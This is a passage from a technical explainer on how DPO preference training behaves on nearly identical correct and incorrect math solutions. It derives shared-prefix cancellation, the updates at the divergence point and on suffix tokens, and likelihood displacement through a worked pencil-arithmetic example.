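# Small edit distances and shared prefixes in DPO training on correct and incorrect solutions

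## DPO and pairs of nearly identical solutions

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit a separate reward model to human judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. In arithmetic and logic, the chosen response is usually a correct solution and the rejected response an incorrect one, and the two are often identical until a wrong number appears. DPO on such pairs can make the correct solution less probable than it was before training. Researchers disagree about how much of this drop is due to the similarity between the two texts, and about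 which aspect of the similarity is responsible.

### The loss and what it leaves open

A language model produces text token by token, a token being a word, a number or a fragment of one. At every position it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write the probability of a whole response as the product of these token probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. For a prompt x, a model π and a response y of L tokens:

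log π(y|x) = Σ log π(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁), summed over k = 1 … L

A response of 17 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 17% and a log-probability of −1.79. If the probability of one token drops to 0.3, the probability of the response drops below 6%. Small drops at many positions also add up.

DPO compares the model in training with a reference model, π_ref, which is a frozen copy from before DPO. Write y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. The margin M is the chosen response's log-probability gain over the reference model minus the rejected response's gain:

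M = [log π(y⁺|x) − log π_ref(y⁺|x)] − [log π(y⁻|x) − log π_ref(y⁻|x)]

The loss for one pair is then −log σ(βM), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that the developer chooses.

This form comes from RLHF, and *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) goes through the derivation. The assumption is that each response has a hidden reward r, and that a judge prefers y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)). The goal is to find the model that maximizes average reward minus β times its divergence from the reference model. If the model can represent any distribution, the solution is π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r gives β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The second term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the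 difference of rewards and leaves βM.

In that derivation, β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model. Its effect is limited when training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Hu and colleagues show that when a dataset has only two responses and one label per prompt, the minimizer of the DPO loss does not depend on the reference model, whatever the value of β. The loss keeps falling as M grows, so early stopping, a limited number of updates and similar constraints are what hold a trained model near its starting point.

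*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives the gradient of the loss as −βc(g⁺ − g⁻), where g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities and c = σ(−βM) is a weight that depends on the margin M. Before the first update, M is 0 and c is one half. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used β = 0.4 for models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. With that β, c falls to 0.12 at a margin of 5 and to 0.02 at a margin of 10, so a pair that the model already separates widely has little further influence. A pair with a margin of −5 has a weight of 0.88.

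The DPO loss depends only on M, the change in the correct solution's log-probability minus the change in the rejected solution's. Suppose the correct solution starts with a log-probability of −6, or a probability of about 0.25%. Training might raise its log-probability by 4 and lower the rejected solution's by 4, which would bring the correct solution's probability to 13.5%. Training could also lower the two log-probabilities by 2 and 10, which would reduce the correct solution's probability to 0.03%. The loss is the same in both cases because M is 8.

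Yuan and colleagues derive a condition for the two outcomes. To first order, one update with step size η changes the log-probabilities by these amounts:

chosen: ηβc (‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩)

rejected: ηβc (⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖²)

The inner product ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is large when the two gradients point the same way. Subtracting the second line from the first gives ηβc‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative, so to this approximation the margin cannot shrink. The chosen response's log-probability rises and the rejected one's falls only if the inner product is smaller than both squared norms. If it lies between them, both log-probabilities fall when the rejected gradient is longer and rise when the chosen gradient is longer. With ‖g⁺‖² = 4, ‖g⁻‖² = 9 and an inner product of 5, the chosen log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected one by −4 (in units of ηβc), so the margin grows by 3. Yuan and colleagues report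 that the rejected gradient is often longer. In their DPO runs on TL;DR, a summarization dataset, both log-probabilities tended to fall. *ChainPrune* (2026) describes the same joint movement on long mathematical reasoning, both for DPO and for SimPO, a variant without a reference model.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) traces a further asymmetry to the logarithm. The logarithm is steepest near zero, so lowering the probability of an already improbable rejected response changes the loss more than raising the chosen response's probability by the same amount, and the rejected term can come to dominate training. If the sum of the two probabilities falls, the lost probability has to go to responses outside the pair.

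Razin and colleagues call this fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". A pair undergoes it if its chosen response becomes less probable over training even though the loss falls and the margin grows. A dataset undergoes it if the average log-probability of its chosen responses falls. They call displacement benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. For example, it is harmless for "3 × 12 = 36" to lose probability to "12 × 3 = 36", but if it loses probability to "3 × 12 = 35", the model has become worse at arithmetic. In one experiment, they trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. "No" and "Never" have no token in common, so displacement does not require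 shared text.

### The pencil problem

A small problem makes the remaining terms concrete. Someone has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 7 pencils away. How many are left?

| Solution | Text | Edit distance | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 3 × 12 = 36 . 36 − 7 = 29 . The answer is 29 . | – | – |
| Rejected, corrupted pair | 3 × 12 = 38 . 36 − 7 = 29 . The answer is 29 . | 1 | 5.9% |
| Rejected, sampled pair | 3 × 12 = 38 . 38 − 7 = 31 . The answer is 31 . | 4 | 23.5% |

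Each solution has 17 tokens when split at the spaces. The edit distance (or Levenshtein distance) is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one solution into the other. Dividing it by the length, here 17, gives the normalized edit distance.

Both rejected solutions start with the same four tokens as the chosen one, "3 × 12 =", which form the shared prefix. Token 5, where they have 38 instead of 36, is the divergence point. Identical tokens after the divergence point make up the shared suffix. The corrupted pair is made by changing one token of the correct solution and keeping the rest, so its suffix is an unbroken run of 12 tokens. In a sampled pair, a model generates both solutions, and they continue independently after the divergence point. In this simple example, 9 of the 12 later tokens still match, in fragments between the wrong numbers. Longer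 solutions also vary in wording, order and length, so fewer tokens may match.

Within the shared prefix, every token has the same context in both responses, so the model assigns it the same probability. After token 5, the contexts differ because one contains a correct product and the other a wrong one, so the model can assign different probabilities to the same "−" or "=".

The corrupted solution also has the right final answer. A developer who sorts sampled solutions by their final answers would label it correct, so someone has to make this pair on purpose. The sampled version is the more natural mistake, since a model that has written 38 and then calculates consistently arrives at 31.

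Edit distance also does not depend on where the edits fall. Changing only the last number in the chosen solution, from 29 to 31, again gives a distance of 1 and a normalized distance of 5.9%, but the shared prefix is now 15 tokens long and the shared suffix is a single full stop.

### Where such pairs come from

One slip is enough to make a solution wrong, and slips are common. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to find the first error in solutions that models based on Qwen2-7B wrote for competition problems from the MATH benchmark. About 60% of these errors were in numerical calculation, and other small slips, such as a wrong substitution or a dropped term, brought the total to about 75%. (The researchers checked 50 of GPT-4o's labels by hand and agreed with 46.) In logic problems, a missing negation or two swapped names can also make a deduction wrong. But these percentages don't measure how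 much text correct and incorrect solutions share. A slip in the first line changes every number that depends on it, and two independent attempts at a problem may not have a sentence in common.

Solutions to the same kind of problem tend to follow a template, and developers often impose one. Xu and colleagues start every sampled solution with the words "Let's think step by step. Step 1:", so all of them share a short opening. But solutions that follow the same plan can still be worded differently. In one *ChainPrune* pair, on an exponential equation, both responses apply the same mathematical transformations throughout, but one opens with a chatty "Alright, so I have this equation to solve" and the other starts directly with the math.

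Solutions generated by tree search share prefixes because several continuations branch off from the same intermediate step, and each keeps everything before that branching point. In *TPO*, Liao, Chu and Wang (2024) started from 10,795 existing pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. They had Qwen2-7B-Instruct continue from intermediate steps of the correct solutions until each problem had ten solutions, eight of them new. They observe that steps with the same content contribute nothing to the margin, and they worry that a model will struggle to distinguish responses that share such steps.

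Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give an example of such a pair in *Marco-o1 v2*. Both responses begin "Alright, I need to break down this task", but one ends with 23 cm and the other with 28 cm. From their own search trees, they pair each correct path with the incorrect path that shares the shortest prefix with it, because too much overlap "can degrade DPO performance". They give this as a reason for the design, not as a measured result. *Towards Stepwise Domain Knowledge-Driven Reasoning Optimization and Reflection Improvement* (2025) does the opposite in one of its sampling rules, pairing sibling nodes of the tree so that the two responses differ only in their last step. The advantage is that the comparison is local. *Branch2Skill* (2026), which uses reasoning trees to extract reusable skills rather than for DPO, makes the same point about siblings, which first differ at one known depth,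 whereas independently sampled solutions may differ at several earlier steps.

Pairs can also be made by deliberate editing. Xu and colleagues prompt a model to corrupt its own correct solutions, one step at a time, by replacing, swapping or deleting a few tokens. Around ten tokens change per step, and a filter keeps only pairs whose Levenshtein distance is below a threshold. These are corrupted pairs like the pencil example, except that each covers a single step, with the earlier correct steps as context, so the shared suffix stops where the step ends. Reduced to one step, the pencil pair would be "3 × 12 = 36 ." against "3 × 12 = 38 .", with a suffix of one token. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) starts from failed solutions instead. An editor repairs the faulty span, and the repaired and original spans form a preference pair that begins at the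 point of failure. The paper gives a DPO loss for such pairs but leaves the comparison with its own training loss to future work.

Pairs of chat responses are much further apart. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) built several sets of pairs on 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset. The average edit distance ranged from 370 tokens, when both responses came from Gemma-2-9B-IT, to 542, when they came from two different models. When Huang and Goyal re-selected pairs for a small distance and a large difference in quality, the averages were still between 339 and 458. The comparison with Xu and colleagues' ten or so tokens is rough, because they count within single steps while Huang and Goyal count over whole responses, and neither figure is corrected for length.

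On the chat pairs, Huang and Goyal found that smaller edit distances went with better results, with a correlation of −0.51 between a dataset's average edit distance and the improvement on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark. Their explanation is that distant responses differ in many irrelevant ways, such as style, and the model learns the wrong things from these differences. By that reasoning, a pair that differs only in the error should be ideal. However, the correlation comes from datasets whose paired responses are hundreds of tokens apart, so it may not hold for pairs that differ by one edit. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes the wider literature as divided, with some methods seeking the strongest possible contrast between the two responses and others the smallest possible difference.

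Pal and colleagues first raised the concern about minimal differences and proposed DPO-Positive, a version of DPO that penalizes chosen responses whose probability falls below their reference probability. Yuan and colleagues report that Pal's group saw chosen log-probabilities decrease when the edit distances in a dataset were small. Xu and colleagues also expect near-identical pairs to lower the likelihood of correct solutions, so they add a stabilizing term to their own loss. Neither Pal's observation nor Xu's expectation shows which part of the overlap does the harm. The corrupted pencil pair has four shared tokens before the wrong number and twelve after it, and edit distance does not distinguish between them. Separating their effects requires a derivation of what one update does at each position, and evidence that real training, with thousands of pairs and many updates, behaves the same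 way.

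## Derivation: the shared prefix cancels and the update falls on the first difference

Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the margin M is a sum over tokens too. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes it out position by position. Let aₖ be the log-probability of the k-th token under the model in training, minus its log-probability under the reference model, given the same preceding text. Then

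M = (a₁⁺ + a₂⁺ + a₃⁺ + …) − (a₁⁻ + a₂⁻ + a₃⁻ + …)

In the pencil problem, the four tokens of the shared prefix, "3 × 12 =", have the same context in both solutions, so a₁⁺ = a₁⁻, and likewise up to a₄. Each of these four numbers enters M once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and drops out. Suppose that training has lowered the log-probability of "=" by 0.2. Both sums are then 0.2 lower, and M is what it would have been if "=" had never moved. Only the terms from token 5 onwards are left:

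M = (a₅⁺ + a₆⁺ + …) − (a₅⁻ + a₆⁻ + …)

The shared prefix's terms cancel for every setting of the model's parameters, not just at the start of training. Their difference is always zero, so its gradient is also zero, and the prefix contributes nothing directly to the DPO gradient, however long it is.

*Chain of Preference Optimization* (2024) calls this "LCP gradient cancellation", after the longest common prefix. In its example, two reasoning paths both begin "5 + 4 = 9 and 9 + 2 =", then one ends in 11 and the other in 15. Only the last of the eleven tokens in each path has a gradient. The paper treats this as a defect because the model learns nothing about the earlier steps, and it builds a separate pair at every step so that each step is compared with an alternative. But the original pair contains no information about which opening is better, since both paths open the same way.

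To compensate for shared steps, Liao and colleagues multiply each reasoning step's term in the margin by a weight that rises to 2 as the two solutions' versions of the step become more similar in meaning. Identical steps get the full weight of 2, but their terms are 0, so the weighting can only affect steps that differ.

### Moving the prefix into the prompt, or masking it

The chosen and rejected responses share a prefix p and continue with s⁺ and s⁻ respectively. Their probabilities are π(p|x) · π(s⁺|x, p) and π(p|x) · π(s⁻|x, p), so π(p|x) cancels in the margin. A developer could therefore move "3 × 12 =" to the end of the prompt and train only on the continuations "36 …" and "38 …" without changing M, the weight c or the gradient. This applies to step-level methods such as Step-DPO, which put the earlier correct steps in the prompt. If such a method does better than DPO on full solutions,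 the reason must be something other than moving the prefix, such as where the continuations stop or which pairs the developers picked.

Masking the prefix leaves the loss unchanged for the same reason. Yin and colleagues set the loss mask to zero on shared prefix tokens so that these tokens "do not contribute to the gradient computation", but in plain DPO they already contribute nothing. Yin and colleagues also describe conservative DPO, which allows for a small probability ε that a label is flipped. Its loss, −(1 − ε) log σ(βM) − ε log σ(−βM), still depends on the model only through M, so the mask makes no difference there.

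A mask also leaves the prefix in the computation. It only removes four terms from a sum, and those terms had already cancelled. The model still reads "3 × 12 =" to predict token 5, and the gradient from token 5 flows back through everything the network computed at those four positions.

The shared prefix cancels only if each of its tokens has the same weight in both responses. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph*, divide each response's sum by its length, as SimPO does. A prefix token then has a weight of 1/L⁺ in the chosen response and 1/L⁻ in the rejected one, so the two cancel only if the lengths are equal. With 20 tokens in the chosen solution and 17 in the rejected one, the net weight is 1/20 − 1/17, or about −0.009. The update then directly lowers the probability of every prefix token, about a sixth as strongly as it raises the probability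 of a chosen token that has no counterpart. If the chosen solution is shorter, the update raises the probability of the prefix tokens instead. Masking the prefix therefore changes training with these losses.

The prefix also fails to cancel exactly in two smaller cases. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and if it switches off different parts for the two responses, the same prefix token gets slightly different probabilities in each. Wu and colleagues also test a version that saves memory by scoring a random subset of positions, drawn separately for each response, so in any one step a prefix token may be in one sum and missing from the other.

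### Prefix tokens can still drift

A gradient contribution of zero does not mean that the probability of the prefix stays put. A language model uses the same parameters at every position, so an update that comes entirely from tokens 5 to 17 also changes the predictions at tokens 1 to 4. To first order, one update changes the log-probability of a prefix token t by

ηβc ⟨∇log π(t), g⁺ − g⁻⟩

The prefix contributes nothing to g⁺ − g⁻, but the inner product of g⁺ − g⁻ with a prefix token's gradient is rarely exactly zero. The prefix can therefore become more or less probable, depending on how its gradients align with the update. Wu and colleagues analyse this coupling token by token, and it allows a token's probability to fall while the margin rises.

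In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) train models to extract records from clinical messages and scientific texts and write them in JSON. Their chosen and rejected outputs often differ by only one wrong label. They show that the terms for all tokens before the first difference cancel. If the model gives one of these shared tokens a low probability after supervised fine-tuning, DPO has no term that would raise it, so the model can remain unsure of that token.

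Fodeh and colleagues then show how a chosen token can lose probability in an update that increases the DPO margin. They call this preferred-token erosion. The change in the margin is the sum of the log-probability changes at chosen tokens minus the sum at rejected tokens. The margin therefore still grows if the other changes raise it by more than the chosen token's fall lowers it.

When the probability of a token in the shared prefix falls, other changes don't even have to make up for it, because the token's probability falls by the same amount in both responses. Suppose the probability of "=" in the pencil prefix drops from 0.9 to 0.5. If nothing else changes, the correct and incorrect solutions both lose 44% of their probability. M stays the same, and so does c, which depends only on M, so the drop doesn't affect later updates on this pair. Another pair in the dataset might raise the probability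 of "=" again, or the developer can add a term to the loss, as Fodeh and colleagues do for chosen tokens whose probability is below a threshold.

### The two tokens at the divergence point

At token 5, the model has read the same text in both solutions and has to choose between 36, 38 and everything else in its vocabulary. It computes a score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Write p for the list of all these probabilities and e(v) for a list with a 1 at token v and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of log p(v) with respect to the logits is e(v) − p. DPO takes the difference of two such gradients:

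[e(36) − p] − [e(38) − p] = e(36) − e(38)

The probabilities cancel. If the logits are free parameters, one update raises the logit of 36 by ηβc, lowers the logit of 38 by the same amount, and leaves all other logits unchanged.

The change in a token's log-probability is the inner product of its own gradient with this update. For the chosen token, in units of ηβc, it is

⟨e(36) − p, e(36) − e(38)⟩ = 1 − p(36) + p(38)

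The log-probability of 36, the chosen token, changes by 1 − p(36) + p(38), which is never negative because p(36) is at most 1. If the model gives 36 a probability of 0.6 and 38 a probability of 0.3, the log-probability of 36 rises by 0.7 units. The log-probability of 38 changes by −(1 + 0.6 − 0.3), or −1.3, and that of every other token changes by p(38) − p(36), or −0.3. The gain for 36 is larger when the model puts most of its probability on 38. With probabilities of 0.1 for 36 and 0.8 for 38, the log-probability of 36 rises by 1.7 units.

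The chosen token's probability rises even when the update is too large for the first-order approximation to be accurate. An update of any size raises that token's logit and no other, so its probability also rises, unless it was already 1.

Yuan and colleagues derive the same quantity, but their theorem swaps the two probabilities, giving 1 + p(chosen) − p(rejected). With p(chosen) = 0.6 and p(rejected) = 0.3, that is 1.3, which is the size of the rejected token's fall. The last line of the proof in their appendix has the correct order, 1 + p(rejected) − p(chosen), which gives 0.7. When p(chosen) is 1, the result should be 0, because a token that is already certain can't gain anything. The appendix version gives 0, but the theorem's version gives 2. Both versions are non-negative, so the error doesn't affect their conclusion that the chosen token rises.

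In the pencil pairs, the solutions diverge at the mistake, because they agree until 38 appears. But two sampled solutions may diverge at the first word, before any mistake, only because of style. The two opening words then compete directly for probability, and the wrong number comes later, in a context that the other solution doesn't share.

### Twenty nats at one position

The prefix adds nothing to the margin, so the remaining positions have to supply all of it. With β = 0.1, the value that Yuan and colleagues used for their DPO runs on summaries, a scaled margin βM of 2 requires an M of 20 nats (units of log-probability with natural logarithms). At that point c is about 0.12.

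Suppose the two solutions differ only in their last token, and the model initially gives the correct number a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.3. All 20 nats have to come from this position, so the odds between the two numbers must rise from 2:1 to about 970 million:1. Even raising the correct number's probability to 1 gains only 0.51 nats, so the other 19.5 have to come from lowering the wrong number's probability from 0.3 to about one in a billion.

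If the solutions instead differ at 200 positions, each position needs to contribute only 0.1 nats. For example, it would be enough for the chosen token's probability to rise from 0.60 to 0.63 and the rejected token's to fall from 0.30 to 0.285.

With free logits, each update adds 2ηβc to the margin for every position where two tokens compete in this way. A pair with one such position needs 200 times as many updates to reach 20 nats as a pair with 200, and its weight c stays closer to one half throughout. In practice, it may never reach 20 nats, since Yuan and colleagues and Liao and colleagues both made only one pass through their training data. A one-token pair then has nearly its full weight whenever it comes up, even if the model already clearly prefers the right number.

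A larger β reduces the log-ratio change needed to reach a given scaled margin. At the β of 0.4 that Xu and colleagues use, a scaled margin of 2 requires a change of 5 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 150. Averaging over length increases the change needed. Wu and colleagues use β = 1 with averaged log-ratios, so if only the last of 200 tokens differs, that token would need a change of 400 nats to reach the same margin.

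If a solution is wrong because of one number, the update should be concentrated on that number, since spreading it over 200 tokens would also change the probabilities of many correct ones. But updating one position for this long also changes parameters that the model uses elsewhere.

### Responses that differ only in the last token

Yuan and colleagues work out the simplest case in their Theorem 1. Their model turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden state, and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. Only this last matrix learns. The hidden states are frozen. Each response is a single token, and the model spreads its probability evenly over N tokens, which include both responses. Under these assumptions,

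⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ = −‖h‖²/N

‖g⁺‖² = ‖g⁻‖² = (N − 1)‖h‖²/N

The inner product is negative, so it is smaller than both squared norms, which meets the condition for the chosen response to rise and the rejected one to fall. In units of ηβc, subtracting gives a change of ‖h‖² for the chosen token and −‖h‖² for the rejected one. This agrees with the formula at the divergence point, since 1 − p(chosen) + p(rejected) is 1 when the two probabilities are equal.

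The direction does not depend on the even spread. Suppose a third token has a probability of 0.9 and the chosen and rejected tokens have 0.05 each. The inner product is now positive, at about 0.72‖h‖². But the squared norm of the chosen gradient is larger, at about 1.72‖h‖², so the chosen token still gains ‖h‖².

The assumption that the hidden states are frozen matters a great deal. Under Theorem 1, the probability of "No" should have risen in Razin and colleagues' experiment with "No" and "Never", but it collapsed. In a real network, the hidden state learns as well, so the logits don't move independently. Suppose the unembedding matrix is fixed and only the hidden state h learns. Each token v has a vector w(v) in the matrix, and its logit is the inner product of w(v) with h. One update changes h by ηβc times w(chosen) − w(rejected), so each token's logit changes by the inner product of its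 own vector with that change in h.

A third token can gain more than the chosen one in this way. Suppose the chosen token has probability 0.6, and the rejected token and a third token have 0.2 each. Let the inner products of their vectors with the difference, chosen minus rejected, be 0, −1 and 2. The probability-weighted average logit change is 0.2, and each token's log-probability changes by its own logit change minus this average. The chosen token's log-probability therefore falls by 0.2 units and the rejected token's by 1.2, while the third token's rises by 1.8. The margin grows by 1 even though the chosen token becomes less probable. Two numbers like 36 and 38 may well have similar vectors, in which case the difference between them is small and could have a larger inner product with some other token's vector than with the chosen one's. So the result that the chosen token never becomes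 less probable at the divergence point applies to free logits, or to a model in which only the last layer learns.

Corollary 2 extends the theorem to longer responses that share everything except their last token. Yuan and colleagues show that at this last token, the chosen response's probability rises and the rejected one's falls. They do not show that the chosen response as a whole becomes more probable, and they say as much below the corollary, although they later summarize the result as ideal behaviour for pairs of this kind. The proof in their appendix shows what is missing. Let S be the inner product of the summed prefix gradients with the difference between the two last-token gradients. In units of ηβc, the changes are

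chosen response: ‖h‖² + S

rejected response: −‖h‖² + S

where h is now the hidden state before the last token. S is the drift of the whole prefix, and both responses get the same amount of it. If S is between −‖h‖² and ‖h‖², the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls. If S is below −‖h‖², both fall. If it is above ‖h‖², both rise.

The pencil problem shows where S might come from. Suppose the solutions have no final full stop, and the rejected one is the chosen one with 36 as its last token, as if someone forgot to subtract: "3 × 12 = 36 . 36 − 7 = 29 . The answer is 36". The first 15 tokens are the same in both. The update raises the logit of 29 and lowers that of 36 in the final context. Because only the last matrix is trained, the update does the same in every context with a similar hidden state. These could include the two places in the prefix where 36 is the correct next token.

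If the model gives 36 a probability of 0.5 and 29 almost none at both of these positions, and the inner product of the hidden state there with the final one is half of ‖h‖², each 36 loses 0.25‖h‖². The 29 in the prefix gains something for the same reason, so the correct solution still has a net gain. A longer solution that used 36 many times could lose more on those tokens than it gains at the end. If the model were 95% sure of each 36, the loss would be only 0.025‖h‖² per token. At least in this example, the tokens the model was least sure about lose the most, as Fodeh and colleagues feared.

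Yuan and colleagues expect S to exceed the threshold more often when the prefix is long, because S then has more terms. But the terms can have either sign, and many may cancel. None of the four response formats in their experiments has a shared prefix without a shared suffix, so those experiments don't settle the question. In their Theorem 3, where the two responses differ in the middle, the probabilities of the prefix tokens do not change. The theorem's model has separate logits for each position and no shared parameters, so it excludes drift by assumption.

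### How much a shared prefix can explain

A shared prefix could lower the probability of a correct solution even when the update works as intended at the first difference. If the correct number there starts at a probability of 0.6, raising it to 1 adds only 0.51 nats to the solution's log-probability, while the possible loss over the prefix is unbounded. For example, if each of 15 prefix tokens loses 0.05 nats, the total loss is 0.75 nats, and the solution ends up with about 79% of its original probability even though the correct number is now certain.

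But the derivation does not determine whether the prefix tokens lose those 0.05 nats or gain them. The direct effect on the prefix is zero, and the indirect effect depends on the text, the model and the rest of the data. If the log-probability of correct solutions fell in dataset after dataset, the cancellation alone would not explain it. An explanation would also have to show why the prefix drifts down more often than up, or why the chosen token itself becomes less likely.

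A long shared prefix also does not distinguish pairs with a small edit distance from other pairs. Two solutions can share their first 100 tokens and then have nothing in common for the next 300. In the corrupted pencil pair, only four of the sixteen shared tokens are in the prefix. The other twelve have different contexts in the two solutions, so their terms in the margin do not cancel.

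## Derivation: the shared text after the first difference

In the corrupted pencil pair, DPO still updates the model on the twelve shared tokens after the wrong number because their gradients don't cancel. Fodeh and colleagues make the same point about JSON records, where brackets and field names after the first wrong label still contribute to the gradient although they have nothing to do with the error. In their two datasets, the tokens that decide whether a record is correct make up only about 20% and 13% of the output.

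Pal and colleagues argue for DPO-Positive on the grounds that this remaining gradient makes the correct solution less probable. Yuan and colleagues restate the argument in their Theorem 3 and work out the size of the change at each position. The theorem covers two responses of equal length that differ only in one token in the middle.

### The update on one suffix token

Take one position in the shared suffix, where both solutions have the token v. Write s⁺ for the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary after the chosen text, and s⁻ for its probabilities after the rejected text. DPO again takes the difference of the two logit gradients:

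[e(v) − s⁺] − [e(v) − s⁻] = s⁻ − s⁺

At the divergence point, the probabilities cancelled and the two tokens remained. Here the token cancels, and the difference between the probabilities remains.

The direction of this update depends on an assumption that Yuan and colleagues take from Pal's group. They assume that the model gives v at least as high a probability after the correct text as after the wrong text, and gives every other token at most as high a probability after the correct text as after the wrong text. Then s⁻ − s⁺ is negative or zero at v and positive or zero everywhere else, so the update lowers the logit of v and raises the logits of the other tokens.

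The derivation also contains a simplification. It subtracts the two gradients as if both contexts had the same adjustable logits at each position, so that a change made for one context applies in full to the other. The change in the log-probability of v in the chosen solution, in units of ηβc, is then

⟨e(v) − s⁺, s⁻ − s⁺⟩

A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to see what happens:

| | v | Second token | Third token |
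|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in the chosen context | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probability in the rejected context | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Change in logit | −0.3 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

The log-probability of v in the chosen solution changes by 0.1 × (−0.3) − 0.05 × 0.15 − 0.05 × 0.15 = −0.045. In the rejected solution, the same shift in the logits changes it by −0.18, so the margin grows by 0.135. Lowering the logit of v reduces its log-probability more where the model is less sure of v, so DPO can widen the gap between two solutions by making a shared token less likely in both.

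### How long the suffix has to be

In the previous section's example, where the model gives 36 a probability of 0.6 and 38 a probability of 0.3, the correct number gains 0.7 units at the divergence point. If each of the twelve suffix tokens loses 0.045, they lose 0.54 in total, and the correct pencil solution still gains 0.16. With 15 suffix tokens, it gains 0.025. With 16 or more, it loses probability, and each further token lowers it more.

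The break-even length depends on how the model distributes the remaining probability. If v has only one competitor, with probability 0.1 in the chosen context and 0.4 in the rejected one, each suffix token loses 0.06 and the break-even length is 12 tokens. If thousands of competitors share the remaining probability evenly, each suffix token loses close to 0.03 and the break-even length is 24.

It depends far more on the model's confidence. Suppose v has a probability of 0.99 after the correct number and 0.98 after the wrong one, with the other two tokens again equal. The loss is then 0.00015 per suffix token, so outweighing a gain of 0.7 takes 4,667 suffix tokens.

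Let a be the probability that the model gives to tokens other than v in the chosen context, and b the corresponding probability in the rejected context. If there are three tokens and the two other than v are equally likely, v's loss in log-probability in the chosen context is proportional to 1.5 · a · (b − a). This is positive only if the model is somewhat unsure of v in the correct solution and more unsure of it in the wrong one. If v is certain after the correct number, a small update can't lower its probability there, however surprising v is after the wrong number. In a well-trained model, many tokens of a worked solution are close to certain, such as "is" after "The answer".

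*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property of the gradient. The absolute values of the entries in a token's logit gradient add up to 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. That is 0.2 for a token at 0.9 and 0.02 for one at 0.99, so confidently predicted tokens contribute little to a response's gradient. *ConfPO* (2025) measured token gradients in Llama-3-Base 8B on ten sampled sentences and found that their sizes had a long-tailed distribution in both chosen and rejected responses. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of likelihood displacement to outlier tokens whose log-probability falls sharply. The number of suffix tokens in a real solution may therefore be a poor guide to the loss, because a few uncertain tokens can outweigh hundreds of certain ones.

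In the pencil pair, the most likely outlier is the 36 that opens the subtraction. It is the obvious next token after "3 × 12 = 36 .", but after "3 × 12 = 38 ." the model is more likely to write 38. If 36 has a probability of 0.95 in the first context and 0.1 in the second, 38 has 0.01 and 0.85, and all other tokens together have 0.04 and 0.05, then the 36 loses 0.05 units. About a third of the probability it loses goes to 38, the number that the pair was supposed to discourage. The other eleven tokens depend much less on the altered number, because 29 is the correct continuation of "36 − 7 =" in either solution. If they behave like the token with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, the correct solution gains about 0.65 units in total.

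### What happens over many updates

The break-even length applies to a single update and shrinks as training continues. The correct number's log-probability can rise by at most 0.51 nats as its probability goes from 0.6 to 1, and it rises less with each update. When the correct number has a probability of 0.95 and the wrong number 0.02, the gain per update is down to 0.07 units, so two suffix tokens that lose 0.045 each are enough to cancel it.

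Suppose the suffix tokens start at a probability of 0.9 in the correct solution and 0.6 in the incorrect one, and the logits of the two contexts keep moving together through many small updates. The probability of the twelve-token correct solution then rises only briefly. By the time the probability of 36 at the divergence point has risen to 0.71, losses in the suffix have cancelled the solution's gain. When 36 reaches 0.96, each suffix token in the correct solution has fallen to about 0.77, and the solution has 24% of its original probability. The margin has grown by 8.1 nats, 4.4 of them from the suffix.

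By the same calculation, if suffix tokens start at probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, training takes much longer to start lowering the probability of the correct solution. The break-even length drops from 4,667 tokens to about 290 by the time the margin reaches about 20 nats. A single pass through the data may not reach that margin, but a developer who trains for many epochs on near-identical pairs can't rely on a result for the first update.

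### The general condition

Theorem 3 is a special case of what Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement, the dependence of each response's update on the other's gradient. By their first-order condition, the chosen log-probability falls when

⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ > ‖g⁺‖²

The left side measures how much probability the chosen response loses when DPO pushes the rejected one down, and the right side measures how much the chosen response gains when DPO pushes it up. The condition applies to any two responses, whether or not their tokens line up.

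Shared tokens enlarge the inner product because their gradients contain the same e(v). Under the shared-logits simplification, a token v that appears in both responses at the same position contributes

(1 − s⁺(v))(1 − s⁻(v)) + Σ s⁺(j)s⁻(j), summed over all j other than v

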